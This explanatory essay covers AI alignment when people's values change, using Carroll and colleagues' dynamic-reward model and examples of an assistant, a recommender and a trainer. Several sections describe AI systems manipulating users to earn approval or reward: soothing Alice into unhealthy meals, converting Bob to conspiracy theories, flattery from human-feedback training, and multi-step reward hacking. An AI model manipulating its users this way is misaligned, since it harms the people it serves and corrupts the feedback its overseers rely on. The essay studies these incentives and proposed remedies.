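# Should an AI serve a person's values as they were at a fixed time, or as they change?

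## The choice between a person's values then and now

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people they serve would want. Most of its methods treat what a person wants as fixed, so that a system can learn it once and then satisfy it. But people change, and an assistant that works with someone for months or years has to choose which of their values to act on. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. Refusing would override an adult who knows what she is asking for, but complying would defeat the purpose of her first instruction, which was to bind her in this situation.

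Carroll and colleagues then change the story so that developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well, so it ignores her first request and supports a routine of unhealthy meals. Alice ends up content and approves of what it did, but at the time of her first request she would have been horrified and might have called it manipulation. Her later approval cannot easily settle whether the assistant served her well, because the assistant produced that approval.

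### The terms

A value is a general goal or principle, such as security, achievement or care for others, that guides choices across many situations. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in adding that choices depend on the relative importance of values, such as how much someone cares about advancement compared with a partner's wishes. A preference is narrower and ranks particular options, such as a salad above a burger. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so the same values can lead to different preferences when circumstances change.

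A reward function turns such judgements into numbers by giving a score to each action in each situation. A policy is a rule for what the AI does in each situation, and the planning horizon is how many steps ahead the AI adds up the scores. Suppose that Alice, when she first makes her request, scores a healthy dinner at 5 and fast food at −5, and that a soothed Alice would score fast food at 8. A policy of healthy dinners scores 5 every evening. A policy of soothing her over fast food scores −5 on the first evening, while she still worries, and 8 on each evening after that. If the AI scores every evening by Alice's view on that evening, healthy dinners have the higher total over four evenings, by 20 to 19. Soothing has the higher total over five evenings, by 27 to 25, and its lead grows with each additional evening. If the AI instead scores the same meals by Alice's original view throughout,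 soothing scores −5 every evening and healthy dinners have the higher total over any horizon.

The principal, here Alice, is the person whose values the AI is meant to serve and whose instructions carry authority. The reference time is the moment at which a designer measures the principal's values to use as a target. Designers can set a reference time without meaning to. If they learn a reward function from someone's judgements and then train a system on it, the system will favour what that person would have rated highly "as they were at reward learning time", in the words of Carroll and colleagues.

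Value extrapolation means working out what a person would want after more information and reflection, rather than what they want now. One well-known form is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Extrapolation alone does not settle whether to serve the worried Alice or the soothed Alice, because it has to start from one of them, and the two may still want different things after reflection.

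### Beliefs, wants and values

Alice's order for fast food could have three different causes. First, she may have changed a belief. Perhaps her doctor has sent good test results, and she now thinks a burger will do her less harm than she feared, though she cares about her health as much as before. An assistant that knew this could lift the restriction without choosing between the earlier and the present Alice, since the earlier Alice would presumably have lifted it too, given the same results.

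Or Alice may be tired and hungry, and her want momentary. A large literature covers how such wants upset plans. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review studies in which people plan to wait for a larger benefit while both options are distant, then switch to the smaller, earlier one as the choice comes near, even though they have learned nothing new. Hunger and scarcity also make people more likely to choose the earlier benefit. Alice's first request suggests that she knows this about herself. She seems not to want her later cravings to decide what she eats. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), call this kind of preference a meta-preference, meaning a preference about what one's own preferences are or will be.

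The third possibility is that Alice's values have changed. She now cares less about a long life and more about eating with friends without counting anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this genuine value change, and they trace it to drift, deliberate choice or transformation. On their account, it gives no ground for ranking the later preferences above or below the earlier ones, whereas learning and reasoning leave a person better informed. Most of the difficulty lies in this case, because neither more facts nor a night's sleep will reconcile her earlier and later values.

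Kanwal and Tran divide what a person wants more finely, into short-term wants, instrumental goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Alice's wish to be someone who looks after herself would belong to the identity layer, which lasts longer than a craving and is more personal than a value like security. This division is useful because it shows that the question of what Alice wants can have several true answers at once.

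In practice the categories are hard to keep apart, and methods that learn a reward function from behaviour tend to confuse them. Carroll and colleagues point out that such a method may infer that people prefer clickbait because they click on it, or that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose. They think that a change of belief, or having eaten enough, should generally not count as a change in someone's reward function, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate these things from preferences. Their second story is ambiguous on this point. The soothing may have persuaded Alice, falsely, that her diet was safe, or it may have made her care less whether it was. A rule against deceiving users would prohibit the first but might not cover the second, which need not involve any false statement.

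Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, make a related distinction using the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might misinform them about what lives there. It might press them, without their noticing, into the view that economic need should override protecting the forest. Or it might leave their beliefs and judgement intact but draft a public comment that misstates their position. In that last case, the action fails to express the person's values even though those values have not changed.

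### Two pure answers

One answer is a fixed snapshot, in which the AI serves the person's values as they were at a reference time, even if those values change later. The best short argument for this comes from the dinner example. If Alice's original scores apply throughout, the assistant cannot improve its result by getting her to score things differently. A snapshot also does what Alice asked, since she made her first request in order to overrule a later self. But the choice of date matters a great deal, because a snapshot taken after the soothing would protect the soothed Alice's values just as firmly.

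The other answer is to follow the person's values as they change, which makes the target an evolving one. The best short argument for this is that tonight's Alice eats the dinner and lives with the consequences, and she may have learned something since the first request. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change a person's values substantially. An assistant that anchors its users to their present values may keep them from experiences that would help them grow. A system that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to a person's future selves.

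In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online essays, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor forestall legitimate ones. An assistant that follows Alice's values as they change leaves room for legitimate changes, but has no protection against illegitimate ones that it causes itself. An assistant that stays loyal to the values Alice had at her first request has that protection, but risks forestalling legitimate changes.

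Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather not choose between the two. They hold that a general assistant should follow not any one set of preferences but the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. That may well be a better way to frame the job, but the standards would still need to specify whether the assistant should serve Alice's earlier values or her current ones when she asks for the burger.

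### Why an AI makes the question harder

A friend who had heard both of Alice's requests would face the same conflict and would probably manage. Carroll and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because people have no settled theory of how to help someone whose values change, yet they generally help one another acceptably. Friends, doctors and advertisers also influence Alice, but one difference is how an AI acquires its behaviour. Training that rewards a high score reinforces any method the system finds for getting one, and changing Alice is one such method when the score depends on her reactions.

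There is reasonable but uneven evidence that conversation with an AI can change people. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate, on a nine-point scale, the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to lower ratings above the midpoint and raise those below it. Ratings that began low rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings that began high fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0. Participants found this chatbot no more likeable or convincing than a neutral one. The sample is small, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people are asked again, which is also where the chatbot pushed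 them, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses exclude this explanation. The study also measured verdicts on particular cases, which may shift while a person's general values stay the same.

A model can still influence people's values without the hidden instructions. Rahman and colleagues had 200 US adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, under a prompt that forbade the model to recommend a decision or advocate any value. The others read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. Compared with the readers, those who had talked with a model shifted towards personal and away from social values by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points. This difference had almost disappeared by the next task. Rahman and colleagues interpret it as a change in which values were active at that moment, which probably left people's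 slower-changing hierarchy of values intact. The effect is modest, but someone who makes a decision during the conversation does so with the shifted priorities. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites evidence that people act on such conversations. In a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking with it for 20 minutes.

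People's wants can also change, and can differ from what they enjoy. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials with a total of 3,534 UK adults. In the longer trial, people talked with a language model every weekday for four weeks, and the researchers had adjusted some versions of the model to seek a relationship with the user. Users rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Users also grew sadder at the end of conversations, more steeply with the relationship-seeking versions, although much of that rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. If the only target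 had been how much these users wanted to continue, the month would have counted as a success.

People usually object when a human helper goes wrong, but they do so less reliably with an AI. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for the potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, potential distortion of belief, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had above-average approval rates. They measured potential rather than proven harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to think or do, and some users may like to defer. Still, user approval is a common training signal, and here, as with the soothed Alice,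 it would reward the wrong behaviour.

### The decisions a designer has to make

Anyone who builds an assistant for Alice has to settle six things, and a decision on one narrows the options for the rest.

1. Whose evaluation scores an action. Alice at the time of her first request, Alice tonight, and Alice years later looking back could each give tonight's burger a different score.
2. What to freeze, if anything. A designer could hold on to Alice's verdict (no fast food) or to her way of reaching verdicts (trust the doctor, distrust the craving). After good test results, only the second would allow the burger.
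3. Which changes count. The assistant needs some test for telling a change of values that it should respect from one that it should not, and the earlier and the later Alice may disagree about the test as well.
4. When a changed person keeps authority. Even if the soothed Alice's values make a poor target, she may still have the right to give the assistant orders, or to switch it off.
5. How a baseline may be revised. Alice could have agreed at the outset that her restriction would lapse on her doctor's word, or after she had asked on three separate days.
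6. How to check the result. Alice's contentment is no proof that the assistant left her values alone, so a check has to compare her with the person she would probably have become without it.

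## Stating the target: whose evaluation scores each action

Researchers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the AI, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores every step. The AI tries to maximize the expected total score. A single reward function represents only one Alice, so a designer cannot use this model to ask whether the earlier or the later Alice should score tonight's burger. Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, in which the person can change and the AI can help to change them.

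### The parts of the model

A DR-MDP has five parts, $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$.

- $S$ is the set of states of the outside world, such as what is in Alice's kitchen.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in. A single cognitive state, $\theta$ (theta), covers everything in someone's mind that affects how they evaluate events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
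- $A$ is the set of actions open to the AI. One of them is usually to do nothing.
- $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability that the world and the person will be in states $s_{t+1}$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ at the next step, given their states now and the AI's action $a_t$. One rule moves the world and the person together, so an action can change either.
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to a step. There is one such function for each $\theta$.

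Because each $\theta$ has its own reward function, a person in one state of mind can score events that happen while they are in another. The Alice who first asked for help can score the burger that the soothed Alice eats, and the soothed Alice can score the salads she ate earlier.

Carroll and colleagues define $\theta$ broadly because they take a reward function to be whatever the best available technique for learning preferences would produce if applied to the person in a given state. Such techniques do not separate cravings and false beliefs from values, so the model does not either.

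Carroll and colleagues doubt that each person has one true reward function behind the shifting ones, and they argue that nobody could find it even if it existed. A designer would have to either correct people's feedback for every bias, which requires an accurate model of human error, or collect the feedback under ideal conditions for judging, which no one can reach. Someone who believes in a true reward function can still use the DR-MDP, because the reward functions a system learns would still appear to change.

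### Three ways to add up the scores

Over $H$ steps the person passes through cognitive states $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_H$. To tell the AI what to maximise, a designer has to turn the whole record of states and actions into one number, $U$. Three formulas are the natural candidates:

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

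$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Initial reward, real-time reward and final reward differ only in the subscript on $\theta$. Initial reward scores every step by the person's values at the start, so its target is fixed. Real-time reward scores each step by the person's values at that step. Final reward scores every step by the person's values at the end. Real-time and final reward both have evolving targets, but only real-time reward keeps the early self's scores for the early steps.

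The arguments for serving the earlier Alice and for serving tonight's Alice also support initial and real-time reward, respectively. Carroll and colleagues compare initial reward to the present-aim theory discussed by Derek Parfit, under which people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to their future ones. The case for final reward is that people tend to refine their judgements over time, so they can evaluate actions better in hindsight, but this holds only if nobody has tampered with those judgements.

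All three formulas also assume that the value of a period is the sum of the values of its steps, which some philosophers of well-being reject. Real-time reward adds together numbers from different selves, so it also assumes that ten points from one self are worth as much as ten points from another.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with Bob, who uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories puts or keeps him in an "influenced" state, in which he is a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state by the next step. The example is simplified, but its premise is realistic. Language models can produce misleading arguments when instructed to, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) states its finding in its title.

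Natural Bob scores being shown the content at −100, and influenced Bob scores it at +100. The appendix to Carroll and colleagues' paper gives the scores for doing nothing, in a second story with the same mathematics. They are +10 from the natural state and −100 from the influenced state. Each score applies to the system's action at any step, whatever state Bob is in at the time. So natural Bob wants not to be shown conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, and influenced Bob wants to be shown them even if he stops believing them.

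Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system runs for five steps. If the system always shows the content, initial reward scores each of the five steps −100, for a total of −500. Real-time reward scores the first step −100, when Bob is still natural, and each of the other four +100, for a total of +300. Final reward scores all five steps +100, for a total of +500. If the system never shows the content, Bob stays natural and each formula scores every step +10, for a total of +50.

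| What the system does | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows the content | −500 | +300 | +500 |
| Never shows it | +50 | +50 | +50 |
| Shows it once, then stops | −60 | −170 | −60 |

In the last row, Bob begins and ends in his natural state, so initial and final reward are equal. Real-time reward is lower because Bob is influenced for one step, and in that step he scores the withdrawal of the content at −100.

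No other sequence of actions scores higher than the best entry in each column. Given the same facts about Bob, a designer who picked initial reward would leave him as he is, and one who picked either of the other two would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The next section explains why evolving targets so often reward changing the person.

Critics might reply that natural Bob's score is too mild. If he really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first showing at −1,000, and the real-time total for always showing the content would fall to −600. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores to get his way, natural Bob could respond, and the escalation would never end. This is a good reason not to let either Bob set his scores strategically, but it doesn't show that −100 was the right score. That score can't be justified within the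 model, which has no common scale for comparing the two Bobs.

### When no policy suits every self

A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it has the highest expected total when $R_\theta$ scores every step. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every reachable $\theta$. Write $V_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total that a policy $\pi$ earns on the scores $R_\theta$. The DR-MDP is ambiguous if no single $\pi$ satisfies

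$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi') \quad \text{for every policy } \pi' \text{ and every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

A cognitive state is reachable if at least one policy gives it some chance of occurring. Bob's case is ambiguous because the best policy for natural Bob is never to show the content and the best policy for influenced Bob is always to show it.

A change in someone's values does not by itself make it ambiguous which policy is best. Suppose influenced Bob were miserable and scored everything the system did at −100. He would be indifferent between policies. Never showing the content would then be best for natural Bob and tied for best for influenced Bob, so a designer could adopt that policy without taking sides. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity in their example depends on the numbers they chose. They defend the numbers as plausible answers from someone in each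 state, which seems fair for an example meant only to show that such conflicts can occur.

One response to the conflict is a compromise proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in which people whose choices will change them take a weighted average of their different selves' utility functions. With equal weights, always showing Bob the content averages 0 (−500 for natural Bob and +500 for influenced Bob), while never showing it averages −225 (+50 and −500). Equal weights therefore favour showing the conspiracy theories, because influenced Bob's two scores are 1,000 points apart and natural Bob's only 550. Natural Bob would need about 65 per cent of the weight to reverse the result. The outcome thus depends on the weights, and Carroll and colleagues note that it remains unclear how to choose them when decisions come in sequence.

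Another response is to appeal to a better-informed self, as coherent extrapolated volition does. In the model this is a privileged reward, where the designer picks one cognitive state, $\theta^*$, and uses $R_{\theta^*}$ for every step. An idealised Bob is probably not reachable, and adding him to $\Theta$ would only give the designer one more self to satisfy. His view resolves the conflict only if the designer has already decided that it overrides the others. Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective that requires every self to prefer the AI's policy to inaction, which a later section examines.

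### Why a richer state does not help

An engineer might suspect that the problem arises only because the state leaves out Bob's mind. An umbrella is worth more in the rain, but the rain doesn't change the reward function, because the weather is part of the state. If Bob's mind is included too, the state becomes $(s, \theta)$, a single reward function takes it as an input, and the DR-MDP becomes an ordinary MDP.

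But that function still has to give one number to the step at which natural Bob sees the content and becomes influenced. Bob would score the step −100 at its start and +100 at its end. Most people would probably use −100, since it comes from Bob's current state. If they do so at every step, they have chosen real-time reward without giving a reason for it. If they leave the number open, they still have to decide whose score to use.

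Carroll and colleagues prove that for any choice of $U$, there is an ordinary MDP with exactly the same optimal policies. To build it, they include the whole history in the state, set the reward to zero until the last step, and then give $U$ as the reward. A single unchanging reward function can therefore represent initial, real-time or final reward equally well. The engineer is right that the problem can be written as an MDP, but someone must first choose which of these three rewards to use.

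### The same numbers in another story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Energised Diana scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants to be nudged even when she is tired and won't welcome it. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same numbers as Bob, so every total in the table above also applies to her. But many people who want the system to respect the earlier Bob will be inclined to side with the later Diana. The same numbers would also fit a tutor who sets hard problems for a reluctant pupil.

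If natural Bob and energised Diana are the right judges, as Carroll and colleagues assume for the sake of argument, no general formula gives the right answer for both. Optimising initial reward leaves Bob unconverted but Diana on the couch, while optimising real-time or final reward gets Diana moving but converts Bob. In their own assessment, Carroll and colleagues mark converting Bob as undesirable but nudging Diana as hard to assess, since she may have good reason to want to be left alone. Diana's case weakens the rule that the earlier self should prevail, though it may not establish the opposite rule.

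One could object that the two cases look identical only because the model omits what makes them different. Influenced Bob holds false beliefs, whereas energised Diana has presumably not been deceived. A designer could add this difference to the model, for example by scoring every step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. That would probably settle Bob's case, but it would help less with Diana's, because her two selves could agree on every fact about exercise. Someone would also still have to decide which beliefs count as correct. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model leaves things out, but they think it is very hard in practice to elicit everything relevant and turn it into scores. Their argument is strongest against the hope that a formula could find the right self from the scores alone. Information about how a person changed could still help, and tests of legitimate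 value change try to use it.

Limiting the amount of change has the same problem. Kanwal and Tran propose comparing how a person's preferences develop under the AI's policy with how they would develop under a baseline policy, and capping the difference both at each step and in total. If the measure of difference depends only on the preferences themselves, Bob and Diana move equally far. A cap strict enough to keep Bob from the conspiracy theories would also stop the trainer. Kanwal and Tran say that cultural and developmental context affects what counts as an appropriate baseline. Taking that context into account could separate the two cases, but it would bring in a judgement from outside the scores.

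### What existing training methods choose

Developers who train a system on a static reward function still choose which self's evaluation counts, because a person in a particular state of mind supplied the scores. Carroll and colleagues work out which objective each common method most resembles. Two of their comparisons involve myopic reward, under which the AI maximises only the current self's score for the next step.

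| Training method | When the person gives the score | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender trained on engagement over many steps | At each step, by clicking or not | Real-time reward |
| Reward model learned at the outset, then used for long-horizon training | Before the interactions begin | Initial reward |
| Standard human-feedback training, counting each token as a step | After reading the whole reply | Final reward |
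| Standard human-feedback training, counting each reply as a step | After that reply | Myopic reward |
| Training on a user's ratings of each reply, added up over a conversation | After each reply | Real-time reward |
| Training on one rating of a whole conversation | At the end | Final reward |

Engagement-driven recommenders match most directly. A click comes from the user as they are at that moment, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect reward, adds up the clicks. Most deployed recommenders are nominally myopic, but they can still account for later effects. In 2016, YouTube's system chose each video by its predicted effect on watch time for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a system on the data it generates, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system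 that plans long-term.

In reward modelling, developers first learn a reward function from people's feedback, then use reinforcement learning to train a system to score highly on it. Carroll and colleagues interpret this as maximising initial reward when all the feedback comes from before the interactions. For example, the developers of a therapy chatbot might learn a client's preferences at the outset and then train the chatbot on simulated conversations. This is only one interpretation, because collecting the feedback at other times would produce a different objective.

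Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the form of reward modelling that developers commonly use for language models. Annotators compare replies, and developers train a reward model to predict which reply they will choose. RLHF appears twice in the table because its classification depends on what counts as a step. If each token (a word or fragment of a word) is a step, the reply can influence annotators as they read, and they judge it in whatever state of mind it has produced. This resembles final reward, and it would explain why RLHF can produce flattery, an authoritative tone and the omission of inconvenient facts. If the whole reply is one step, the same training resembles myopic reward. Both readings are valid, so the statement "RLHF optimises final reward" assumes that each token is a step.

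These matches depend on three simplifications:

- What the system observes has to be enough to reveal the cognitive state of the person giving feedback.
- People in the same cognitive state have to change in the same ways, so that feedback from many people can stand in for feedback from one.
- Training has to cover the range of people and situations that the system will meet in use.

Carroll and colleagues do not claim that these assumptions hold in practice. When the assumptions fail, the reward model learns a mixture of evaluations from different people in different states of mind, which amounts to a privileged reward for someone who may not exist. They think this mixture is unlikely to balance the selves correctly by accident, so they regard their mapping as a favourable interpretation of current methods.

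The final-reward reading of RLHF also assumes that annotators return to the same starting state before each reply, which they probably do not. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, points out that people's preferences shift as they label many examples in a row, while reward models treat the labels as independent. Comparisons are also ambiguous, because someone who prefers one sequence of behaviour to another may be adding up the reward in each or judging how far each fell short of the best possible behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) treats these as different models of preference and considers how to influence people so that their answers fit the model a developer has assumed. The answers then depend partly on how the developer prepared the annotators, even before the AI affects them.

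A more basic problem is that the annotator is usually not the user. In Bob's example, Bob both scores the system and is changed by it. In standard RLHF, a hired annotator scores replies to someone else, so training directly rewards persuading the annotator. Bob then receives a system that has learned what persuades annotators, which may not persuade him. If he is the principal, the target may have been set without using his evaluations, either earlier or later.

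### Whether newer training changes the mapping

This mapping dates from 2024. Whether it fits a model trained in 2025 or 2026 depends on who gave the feedback, when they gave it, and over how many steps training added it up. The basic arrangement was still standard in 2025, when *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* described a reward model as mapping text to a single number. That number still reflects somebody's state of mind at some moment.

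Training on users' own ratings would make the biggest difference. As far as Carroll and colleagues knew when they wrote their paper, developers did not commonly collect a user's ratings throughout a conversation and train on the total. In his October talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described a similar experiment, in which his team used reinforcement learning on a safety-trained model to get more thumbs-up from users. Such feedback removes the gap between annotator and user, but it also lets the system gain approval by influencing the user, so a developer who switched to it would move closer to Bob's example.

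If a program earns its reward by passing a set of automatic tests, the score doesn't depend on anyone's cognitive state, so initial, real-time and final reward are the same for that part of the training. A developer who relied mainly on such tests would make less of the system's behaviour depend on any particular self's approval. But tests can hardly determine whether Alice should have the burger, so an assistant that helps with her meals would still need human judgement somewhere in its training. Until the developer of a 2025 or 2026 assistant discloses whose judgement was used and when they gave it, we can only guess which row of the table the assistant belongs in.

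## Testing the evolving target: the reward for changing the person

Real-time reward and final reward, the two objectives with evolving targets, score the AI's actions by the person's later values. An AI can raise its score by doing more of what the person already values, or by changing the person to value what it is doing.

### How the reward for influence arises

In the dinner example, an assistant that maximises real-time reward would soothe Alice. This loses 10 points on the first evening, when she is still worried, but gains 3 points on every later evening compared with healthy dinners, so the assistant is ahead by the fifth. The gain depends on Alice being easier to satisfy once she has been soothed. If she then scored fast food at only 4, the assistant would do better to leave her worried and help her eat well.

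Final reward removes even the cost of the first evening. The soothed Alice scores that dinner too, so soothing pays from the first step.

### Influence and the inaction baseline

To say that an AI influenced someone, we need to know how they would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the AI always does nothing. Write $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ for the sequence of cognitive states a person passes through. The probabilities of the different sequences under $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ are the inaction baseline. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

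$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it changes how Alice develops. If even one optimal policy leaves her to develop as she would have anyway, there is no such incentive, because the AI can do just as well without influencing her.

This definition covers influence whether or not it is harmful or intended, so it includes changes that the AI causes only as a side effect. A good tutor influences a pupil, and an assistant influences Alice if it keeps her eating vegetables when she would otherwise have drifted away from them. The baseline is easiest to imagine before Alice installs the assistant, because once she relies on it, its silence would also affect her.

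### When a long horizon makes influence optimal

Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time reward creates an influence incentive in a fairly broad class of cases if the horizon is long enough. Their theorem covers a DR-MDP with finitely many states and actions and two reward functions, one for the person's original cognitive state, $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and one for a changed state, $\theta_{\text{new}}$. It assumes that actions have deterministic effects and that the AI can reach a situation in which a particular action permanently changes the person.

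Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the long-run average real-time reward per step when the AI follows policy $\pi$ from world state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$:

$$\bar r(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\, U_{\text{real-time}}(\text{first } h \text{ steps}).$$

Let $s'$ be the world state just after the change, $s_0$ the starting state, and $\Pi_{\text{old}}$ the set of policies that never change the person. If some policy $\pi$ satisfies

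$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{new}}) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\text{old}}} \bar r(\pi', s_0, \theta_{\text{old}}) > \epsilon$$

for a positive margin $\epsilon$, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the AI can earn more per step on average after changing the person than it ever could without changing them, then with enough steps every best policy changes them.

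The reason is that changing the person loses a fixed amount of reward, while the total gain grows with every step. If the soothed Alice scored fast food at 5.1 instead of 8, the gain would be only 0.1 an evening, and it would take more than a hundred evenings to make up for the loss. As long as the change was permanent, though, the gain would still eventually exceed the loss.

The theorem gives no general figure for how long the horizon must be, and it concerns optimal policies, which a trained system may never find. Like real-time reward, it also assumes that different selves score on one scale. A designer could make the theorem's condition fail by rescaling the scores so that neither self's best average exceeded the other's, but nothing in the scores themselves would justify the new scale.

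### Why a short horizon is no cure

If long horizons create the incentive to change the person, one obvious response is to shorten them. Carroll and colleagues find that the length of the horizon affects influence in three ways, not all in the same direction.

A short horizon limits what an AI can learn to do. If wearing down Alice's concern for her health takes twenty conversations, an assistant trained on spans of ten never completes the process and is never rewarded for it. A short horizon can also remove the incentive to influence someone even when the AI is able to. The system in Bob's example can convert him in a single step, but under real-time reward, doing so increases its total reward only if it plans at least three steps ahead.

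However, a short horizon also hides delayed harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that can show clickbait, which gets more engagement at first but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. To use invented numbers, suppose a trusting user scores an ordinary article at 2 and clickbait at 3. After one piece of clickbait, the user is permanently disillusioned and scores an ordinary article at 0 and clickbait at 1.

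Clickbait initially earns 3 points and an ordinary article earns 2, so a recommender that looks one step ahead shows clickbait. This disillusions the user, after which clickbait earns 1 point and an ordinary article earns 0, so the recommender keeps showing clickbait. Over 100 steps it collects 102 points, when ordinary articles would have earned 200. Over two steps, showing clickbait twice earns 4 points, while an ordinary article followed by clickbait earns 5. A recommender that looks two steps ahead therefore starts with the ordinary article, and if it replans at every step, it postpones the clickbait forever. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

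The one-step recommender gains nothing from the user's disillusionment. It changes the user because it doesn't account for the later harm. Lengthening its horizon would fix that, but would also let it influence the user in slower ways that bring more reward.

### Changing the objective

Training a myopic AI, which maximises only its next score, still allows clickbait-like harms and also sacrifices useful long-term help. For example, cooking lessons might annoy Alice for a fortnight before she benefits from them. *MONA* (2025) proposes restoring some foresight by including in the AI's immediate reward an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. The AI still maximises only its immediate reward, so it has no reason to learn a long scheme that the overseer doesn't understand, since the scheme would earn no extra approval. *MONA* presents this as replacing multi-step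 reward hacking, where a system scores well over many steps without doing what its designers intended, with a single-step kind that is easier to address. One soothing reply might still win approval if Alice is the overseer, and if someone else is, the assistant will act on that person's view of her future.

Another repair, which Carroll and colleagues call natural shifts reward, scores each step by the values the person would probably have had at that step without the AI:

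$$U_{\text{natural}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that Alice would have stopped worrying by March on her own, and that a relaxed Alice scores fast food at 8 and a healthy dinner at 2. In March, fast food then scores $0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times (-5) = 5.4$, and a healthy dinner scores $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 5 = 2.6$. The target follows how Alice is expected to change on her own, and the AI can't alter the 80 per cent by soothing her.

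Natural shifts reward has two main drawbacks. First, it doesn't reward the AI for helping people improve their values beyond what they would have managed alone. If a therapy chatbot helps a client to a better outlook, it is still scored by the values the client would have had without the therapy. Second, it doesn't remove every incentive to influence people, because a person's natural values may favour something that would change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Without the AI he would go on longing, so natural shifts reward gives the AI an incentive to push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

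The strictest repair keeps real-time reward but allows only policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{real-time}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

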